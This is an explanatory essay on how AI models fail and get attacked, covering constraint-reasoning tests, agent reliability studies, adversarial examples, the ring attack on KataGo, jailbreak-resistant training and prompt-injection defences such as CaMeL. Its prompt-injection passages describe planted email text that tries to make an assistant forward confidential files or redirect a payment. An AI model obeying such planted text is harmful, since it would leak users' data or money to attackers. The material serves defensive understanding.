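| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, with a lead well within the margin of error. The human score is inflated because the same people's ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the test.

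Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on questions like the car wash because it never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the constrained action in both versions. Its correct answers to the constrained versions of those pairs are therefore no evidence that it used the constraint. Li and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason, and they say the phrase describes the model's behaviour, not what goes on inside it.

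All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones, so a test with only constrained questions overstates the accuracy of every model. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the constrained versions right, but only about 80% when the versions with and without the constraint count equally.

Security teams already know this problem from malware detectors, where $p_A$ is the share of malicious files the detector catches and $p_R$ is the share of harmless files it flags. A vendor can raise $p_A$ by making the detector flag all files more readily, and this would look like progress on a test with only malicious files.

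The original mistake has not gone away either. In 16 of the pairs, the hidden constraint is that some object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash. On the constrained versions of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. In one scenario, the user wants new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, and the models correctly said "drive" in just 46% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, which had passed the car-wash question in every phrasing, got 48% on these 16. On HOB, a broader set of questions from the same researchers, it got 32% of this type right. The test conditions differed, as here the model could write more than one word, but its success on the car-wash question was clearly a poor guide to how it would do on others that depend on the same fact.

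### Models that know better

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that models often have the relevant common-sense knowledge but fail to use it. They wrote 1,145 requests that each depend on something impossible, and added numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. One user wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, for instance, and another wants to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan anyway.

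The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time. Some models identified the problem but continued anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of its answers. Models that failed in this way often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task.

These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already gotten wrong. But the figures suggest that adding more facts to the training data would not be enough to prevent such failures.

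Wu and colleagues report that adding simple instructions to the prompt closed much of the gap. But every request in their test contains a trap, so an instruction that only made models more suspicious would also raise their scores. Li and colleagues checked for this by using their paired questions to test three instructions on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. One instruction asked the model to list the conditions for success before answering. It left GPT-5.4's accuracy on constrained questions almost unchanged, but made the model apply constraints that weren't there about five percentage points more often.

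### Where the first mistake comes

Another measure of progress is Sato's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. GPT-5.2, which also had trouble counting ones, had a horizon of ten characters for judging whether brackets balance. It accepted an eleven-character string as balanced, which is impossible because eleven is an odd number. For a drawing of five points joined by four lines, it said at least three colours were needed to give linked points different colours, when two are enough.

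Sato tested the 11 December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 under strict settings, without tools or intermediate working. A calculator would remove the multiplication errors if the model used it. But the version that reasons before answering also made errors with brackets, so the strict settings explain only part of the problem.

OpenAI has released several models since then, and Sato's results can't tell us whether they still stumble on the same strings. Even if they don't, OpenAI might have corrected the published examples without curing the underlying weakness. The horizon is useful here because a corrected example only moves it as far as the next mistake. Suppose a model gets a random 1% of multiplications wrong. The chance that it makes no mistake in the 100 products up to 10 × 10 is

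$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

and for the 400 products up to 20 × 20 it is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. To push the horizon much further, a developer has to remove errors from all the small problems, including those nobody has complained about.

Sato found signs of this deeper kind of improvement in the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest models tended to get a multiplication right if it appeared often in a large sample of web text, which suggests that they had partly memorised the answers. This link almost disappeared in the largest models. Answers that were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, as happens when people carry a digit wrongly, made up 58% of the smallest model's errors and 90% of the largest model's. Sato concludes that bigger models increasingly work the answer out instead of recalling it.

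Errors fell steeply as the models grew, although the two largest made about the same number. The remaining mistakes were more often in sums with many carries, which people also find hard. That makes the mistakes easier to anticipate, so in this narrow area larger models are less brittle as well as more accurate.

### Two years of AI agents

An agent's work is very different from arithmetic, because it may take dozens of steps and change things along the way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 releases such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

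The models worked through two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research and office tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They then calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

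To measure consistency, they take the share $p_t$ of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and average over all $T$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task adds the most if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and nothing if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, its failures are scattered. Its consistency is $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, and it has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of completing a given task five times in a row. If the second always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest, its failures are fixed and its consistency is 1.0.

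(With only five attempts per task, the agent with scattered failures would score about 0.71 on average. Chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, which adds $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 5 = 0.072$.)

The perfectly consistent agent may still be brittle. The tasks it always fails could include ones a child could do, or slight variations on tasks it handles well. It is the better of the two if its owner knows which tasks it can't do and gives them to someone else. If an opponent finds out first, the opponent can exploit those failures, as with the detector that has a blind spot.

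An agent's consistency score can also fall as the agent improves. If its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, that task's contribution to the score drops from 0.64 to zero. Flat consistency scores are therefore weak evidence that agents fail as often as they used to.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. No model was very consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions across attempts, but in a different order.

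Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, although the newest models handled it modestly better. Recent models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

The clearest progress was in *calibration*, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compute

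$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group that succeeded and $\bar{c}_b$ is the average confidence in it. Many of the older models did badly on this measure. Recent ones do much better, especially Anthropic's.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent may not show which of its answers are wrong. If it reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them, its owner can't tell from its confidence which tenth to check. Finding the errors also requires *discrimination*, which is how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measure it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but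 not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

A security team could use a calibrated agent's confidence scores to estimate how many of a day's 500 alerts the agent misjudged. But if the agent lacks discrimination, meaning its confidence is no lower when it is wrong than when it is right, the team would still have to recheck all 500 to find the errors.

The study provides limited evidence about security. It covered only two sets of tasks, including just 26 airline tasks, and ran each set in only one harness. It also left out deliberate attacks, so its results apply to ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the agent fail.

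### Small changes in wording

Many agents handled reworded instructions poorly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in more detail in *Brittlebench*, altering questions from standard tests without changing the right answer. Across six multiple-choice tests, they measured how many percentage points each model's score fell under the most damaging change of each kind.

| | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the question | Paraphrases |
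|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, matches the loss that stray characters caused in Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. Such characters barely affect leading models, but typos caused about as large a loss in GPT-5 as in Llama. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but only reduced its average loss from word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

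Paraphrasing the questions hurt most models' performance surprisingly little. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, which could explain the small effect. The researchers ran each version only once, so some changes in individual answers could be due to chance. GPT-5 would probably do better with more reasoning.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests when models break down, using 100 school mathematics problems turned into 4,473 variants at up to five levels of difficulty. It defines a model's *collapse point* as the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

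None of the four models she tested, all from 2025 or earlier, collapsed under paraphrasing. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also withstood typos, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences. This is good evidence that some kinds of brittleness shrink as models get better. For security tools, the closest equivalent of a paraphrase is code rewritten without changing what it does, and models that can handle reworded school problems may not be able to handle rewritten code.

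However, every model's accuracy fell sharply when the text contained instructions that contradicted the task. Impossible problems were even harder. The three larger models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number instead of pointing out that the problem made no sense. They identified the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases, while Microsoft's small phi4-mini did so in 47%. The o4-mini model, which solved 98% of the original problems, was no better at this than GPT-4o mini. The newer models that Wu and colleagues tested have the same weakness, so it has lasted through at least one generation of progress.

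### Repairing a cause or a known example

The best evidence that failures on easy tasks disappear as models improve comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

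Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the foundation keeps the games used for these scores out of general circulation, though the developers may still have used similar games to prepare the model. A score of 62.7% also falls well short on games that people can solve. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which had features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Much of the remaining gap was therefore due to the software around the model, which supports the view that the whole system should be judged rather than the model alone.

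A higher score on new games shows that models have become more capable, but not that they have stopped failing on easy cases. To test whether they have, we can compare older and newer models from the same company on questions designed to catch such failures.

| Older and newer model | Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | HOB questions like the car wash (Li and colleagues) | 63.3% | 60.6% |
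| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Pro | Selectivity on CORE-100 (Li and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Pro | Impossible requests (Wu and colleagues) | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Impossible requests (Wu and colleagues) | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Impossible requests (Wu and colleagues) | 44.5% | 54.8% |

Three of the five comparisons show progress, but one of those gains, DeepSeek's in selectivity, is small enough that it could be due to chance. None of the gains is as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of all ten models, yet it did worse than its predecessor on impossible requests. The way the researchers selected those requests may have put some models at a disadvantage, but a general fix for this kind of failure should have helped on both tests.

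If a developer had only corrected known examples, the model would answer the famous car wash question correctly but fail on similar questions. If the developer had only made the model more cautious, it would answer the similar questions correctly too, but it would wrongly say "drive" to someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that had learned to use the constraint would answer all of these correctly.

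Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit any of these descriptions neatly. Anthropic released it in the month the car-wash question spread, so its perfect score on the 16 similar pairs probably didn't come from training on that question. It seems to have learned something more general. But it also applied constraints that weren't there, and it correctly answered only 81% of the car-wash-type questions in HOB, where it answered in its own words instead of picking one of two options.

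Psychological tests show a similar pattern. In *theory of mind* tasks, a model has to work out what someone else believes, such as what a person expects to find in a box with the wrong label. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that early models mostly failed these tasks, while later ones such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard versions but still make mistakes after simple changes to them. GPT-4o and o1-mini are no longer recent models. The standard tasks are also well known, so models may have learned to solve them without becoming equally good at working out what others believe.

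A security team can check whether a new model has fixed an old failure by writing test cases after the model's release, in pairs that differ by one decisive fact, and counting the errors on both sides of the pairs. If the old model judged a malicious script harmless, the new one should flag variants of that script it has never seen, but not a nearly identical script that does no harm.

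## Whether an opponent can find the weak points and whether they can be closed

The car-wash question became famous because someone happened to notice it. An opponent with access to a model can instead use a computer to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers first discovered how well such searches work by trying them on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows.

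### Small changes that add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled a whole set of the altered photographs "ostrich", though they looked the same as the originals to a person.

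Random changes did much less harm. When the researchers covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes chosen by the search reduced accuracy to zero, even though they were only about a sixteenth as large. Testing only with random noise would have made the classifier seem robust.

The altered images also fooled networks that had played no part in creating them. In one comparison, a network misclassified 20.3% of digits altered to fool a larger network, but only 5% of digits distorted by random noise more than four times as strong. Some altered images fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker may therefore be able to find an adversarial example on one model and use it against another.

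A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs little more than addition. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each input $x_i$, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i.$$

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker who wants to lower the score makes each input slightly smaller if its weight is positive and slightly larger if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If each input changes by $\varepsilon$ and the average size of the weights is $m$, the score falls by

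$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

With 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a person would hardly notice a pixel that is 0.01 darker. But a picture that had a score of 0.5 now has a score of −0.5, so its label changes from "cat" to "dog".

Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. With all weights at 0.1 or −0.1, they would typically move the score by only $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. Aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$, while random ones add up in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The difference therefore grows with the number of inputs, and even a small photograph has many thousands.

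Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common neural networks, though more complicated than one long sum, are built from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their attack treats the network as if it were linear near a given picture and changes all the pixels in a single step. It made one network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers, although people could still read the digits easily.

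The explanation is probably incomplete. If it were exactly right, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region of inputs, within which the network's output changes along a straight line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the output bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. So the sum shows how small changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully describe what happens inside a deep network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a theoretical case that most networks of a type common in image recognition have this weakness.

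### Training on attacks

The obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacks found against it so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues kept generating new attacks against the current version of the network as it trained. The share of altered digits that fooled it fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded at least 86% of the time.

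However, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The measurement of the improvement also used the same quick attack as the training, and an opponent might look for a different one. The board game Go has provided one of the clearest tests of what happens when an opponent does.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the promising ones. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

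In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the full version of KataGo and learned little. The researchers therefore had it play early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions with more search. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

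The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

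The researchers then repeated the training against the repaired program and got a completely different attack. The new adversary steers KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones. It then surrounds and captures the group, and KataGo loses too many stones to recover. KataGo's network misjudges whether such a ring is safe. For most of the game, it usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

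KataGo lost most games even when the researchers gave it far more search than it needs to outplay any human. The passing rule was switched off in these games, so it can't have caused the losses.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search makes the attack less reliable, but nobody could use enough in practice to stop it.

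The adversary beats KataGo even though it is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. The adversary's wins are therefore evidence that KataGo is brittle, which they would hardly be if the adversary were simply the stronger player.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such opponents.

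One of the researchers, an expert Go player, did much better than the adversary after studying its games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs. The adversary predicted its opponents' moves as if they were all KataGo, whereas a person who understands the method can adapt it to another program.

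Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, more than most hobbyists could afford. But once the attack was known, anyone could use it for free. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since it became public in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. So years of ordinary use without such a failure were poor evidence that the program was safe from an opponent.

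### Three attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and his co-authors then trained the adversary further against such networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

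Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training and built two others. They wanted a program that doesn't make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute can't reliably beat.

The research team first tested later versions of KataGo. Its developers had kept adding positions to its training by hand as players found new kinds of ring of stones, until a few tenths of a percent of practice games began from them. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary. But a newly trained adversary won 65% of games against it when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and 27% when it used 65,536, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

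Another new adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could then take one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

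In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a bigger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, the researchers automated this contest. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against an adversary, a much larger share than in the official training. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. But the last adversary, trained against that program, beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

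The researchers also tested the program against a new adversary that had not been part of the nine rounds. This adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It also used a ring. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had given the program some protection.

The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and his co-authors therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

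The original adversary, which had never played this program before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks. The researchers now suspect self-play training, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that exposes a shared mistake.

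| Defence | Original adversary | Adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Never won | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Not reported | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

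The researchers used different amounts of computing power for the adversaries, so the figures in the last column can't be used to rank the defences. The May 2024 network, for example, isn't necessarily worse than its predecessor.

A later experiment looks more encouraging. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer architectures in one network and trained it on a million human games instead of self-play. It then played the original adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The adversary won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network with the same training. The combined network was also stronger in ordinary games. But the researchers didn't train a new adversary against it, and all the defences that Tseng tested also did well against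 the original adversary.

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. The win rates above are from older networks, so we can't infer from them how often a new adversary would beat the 2026 ones.

Some of the results favor defenders. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Wang and his co-authors found that after adversarial training, the attacker also needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate. They consider it plausible that with much more such training, beating KataGo could require an impractical amount of computing power. But KataGo would have to learn something general about rings for that to happen. Different rings pose much the same problem to a human player, but KataGo seemed to learn them almost one at a time.

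### How far the result carries over to language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected defence to be easier there than almost anywhere else. KataGo is far better than any human, so a lack of skill can't explain its losses. An opponent has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn. The researchers also knew exactly which weakness they wanted to remove, and it is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

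A Go program also loses nothing by resisting attacks, since that is part of playing well, but a language model often becomes less useful. An email assistant that ignored every sentence that looked like an instruction would be safer from planted commands, but it would miss requests like "please send me the report by Friday". An attacker on a language model can write any text at all, so there are far more possible attacks to defend against than in Go.

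In other respects the Go experiments favoured the attacker. KataGo never changed while the adversary trained, and the adversary could query KataGo's network without limit. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can limit how often people use it, suspend suspicious accounts and replace the model. It can also check the model's actions before they take effect, whereas KataGo's moves counted immediately. The company loses most of these advantages if the attacker can download the model or buy the same product and practise on it.

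The Go results undermine the argument that enough capability will by itself make a system safe from attack, because KataGo was superhuman and still lost reliably to the ring attack. They don't prove that every language model has an equally reliable weakness.

Experiments with language models have also had partial success. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model together with an attacker model that tried to make it answer harmful requests. It then tested the trained model with three established attack methods that adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking. These attacks succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model and 7% to 25% of the time after the training.

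As in Go, the training helped most against the kind of attack it mainly focused on, in this case attacks written in readable language. The two methods that produce such text succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time. The third method still succeeded 25.3% of the time, and its success rate was slightly lower, at 23.4%, against an earlier defence. The test used existing attack methods, but a determined opponent could train a new attacker against the finished model, as the Go researchers did.

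### Malware detectors

Many security products use a learned model to decide whether a file is malicious. The model turns features of the file into a score, and the product blocks the file if the score reaches a threshold. An attacker wants a file that scores below the threshold and still does damage.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) applies ideas from image recognition to malware, including the argument that many small changes can add up to a large one. An attacker who changes a photograph has to keep it looking the same to a person. With malware, the program has to keep doing the same thing when it runs, so the attacker can't change every part of it by 1%, because most such edits would break it. But the changes don't have to be hidden from people, so they can be as large as the attacker likes if the program still works. The same freedom to rewrite code could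 cause trouble for AI agents that search software for flaws.

The Go attack required a copy of KataGo, and attackers can often buy a copy of a security product. They can then test altered files on it until one gets through, without the victim seeing the failed versions. A file that fools one detector may also fool another, as Szegedy and his co-authors found with images.

One advantage detectors have over KataGo in these experiments is that their makers can update them frequently. An update that recognises last week's malicious file is like a KataGo network that has learned to counter last year's ring attack. It stops everyone who reuses the old attack, which is very useful because most criminals probably don't develop their own. It does much less against someone who can run the search again. The survey dates from 2021, so it doesn't show how often such a search succeeds against current products.

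### Prompt injection

AI agents that read emails, web pages or log files can also be attacked through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text in that material that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. For example, an email to an employee might contain a sentence asking the company's AI assistant to forward confidential files. The user's request and the email both reach the model as text, so the model has to work out from context which to obey.

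One defence is a filter that looks for suspicious text before the agent reads it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a program for testing such defences, rewords a planted instruction without changing its meaning until a version gets past the defence. Its developers think it would be worthwhile to train a filter on these rewordings, because it would recognise more varied attacks, but AutoDojo could then attack the improved filter in the same way. They write that the attacker "always moves last". The Go adversaries also beat each new defence this way.

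The strongest defences in the tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict which sources an agent can use for the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber, and a planted sentence in an email gives a different bank account. If the payment tool accepts account numbers only from the user's address book, the money can't go to the attacker, even if the planted text fools the model.

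Restricting how an agent can act on what it reads can rule out particular harmful actions, but it can also block legitimate tasks, and an agent that can never act on anything it reads has little use. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, for example, the account number has to come from the email. Unless a person checks the number, the system must either trust the email or refuse to pay.

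*AutoDojo* gives figures from a single round of tests, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. That matters less for its main claim, since one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

Official texts differ on how much protection is realistic. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk uses to be resilient against attacks of this kind. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* (2025) argues that this is an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" is taken literally. It also quotes the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which found that a better understanding of models had advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner". In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of five governments told organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from AI agents, in effect advising them to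 plan for failures.

The Edinburgh article adds that many developers now build on models made by someone else, so they inherit any flaws in those models. If hundreds of security products use the same underlying model, an attacker who fools one product with a planted sentence has a good chance of fooling the others the same way.

### Why failures cost the two sides differently

Attackers use AI agents too, and these agents are also unreliable. But an attacker can usually afford more failures than a defender. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

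$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

An attacker whose agent works only 20% of the time has about an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A defender who stops 98% of attempts is much more reliable on each one, but has only about a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of stopping all of 100 attempts. The attacker mostly just loses time when the agent fails, whereas even a 2% failure rate will probably let someone break in to the defender's system.

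Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose the attacker's agent succeeds 20% of the time because one company in five has a flaw it can use. Ten attempts on the same company then have only a 20% chance of success, because if the first attempt fails, the rest fail for the same reason. Ten attempts on ten randomly chosen companies still have an 89% chance of at least one success. Repetition therefore helps a criminal who will rob anyone more than a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

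The defender's 98% can result from a similar pattern, as it did for the detector that missed every attack from one family in 50. An attacker who picks one family at random and repeats it 100 times has a 98% chance of failing every time and a 2% chance of succeeding every time. The average is two break-ins, the same as for 100 independent attempts.

More generally, let $p$ vary from one target or method to another, and write $E$ for the average over them. Then

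$$E\big[(1-p)^n\big] \geq \big(1 - E[p]\big)^n.$$

The left side is the probability that an attacker who sticks with one randomly chosen target or method fails $n$ times in a row. The right side is the same probability calculated as if every attempt had the average chance of success. When failures share a cause, a first break-in is therefore less likely than it would be under that assumption, but further break-ins are more likely once one has happened.

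This helps the defender only if the attacker doesn't know where the blind spots are. An attacker who has found one will use it every time. Attackers also learn from failure. The Go adversary lost almost all its games at first but eventually won 97% of them against an opponent using a superhuman search setting, so its initial success rate would have greatly understated its eventual one.

Defenders can learn from failed attempts as well, provided they see them. Suppose the attacker's agent succeeds 20% of the time, and the defender notices a share $q$ of its failures and locks the attacker out for good. With unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of getting in before being locked out is

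$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8q}.$$

If an attacker succeeds on 20% of its attempts and can keep trying until the defender notices a failure, its chance of getting in is about 71% when the defender notices one failure in ten, and about 33% when the defender notices half of them. Decoys, such as the fake login details that fooled AI attackers in Horizon3's tests, help the defender notice more failures because an attacker that uses one sets off an alarm.

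An attacker who can practise on a copy avoids this risk, because the failures happen on the attacker's own computer. A company that relies only on a product anyone can buy lets attackers practise this way. If the company adds checks that outsiders can't copy, such as decoys or rules specific to its own network, attackers must make at least some of their mistakes on the live system, where someone can notice them.

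## How reliably AI finds flaws in software

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement and calls the number extraordinary. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

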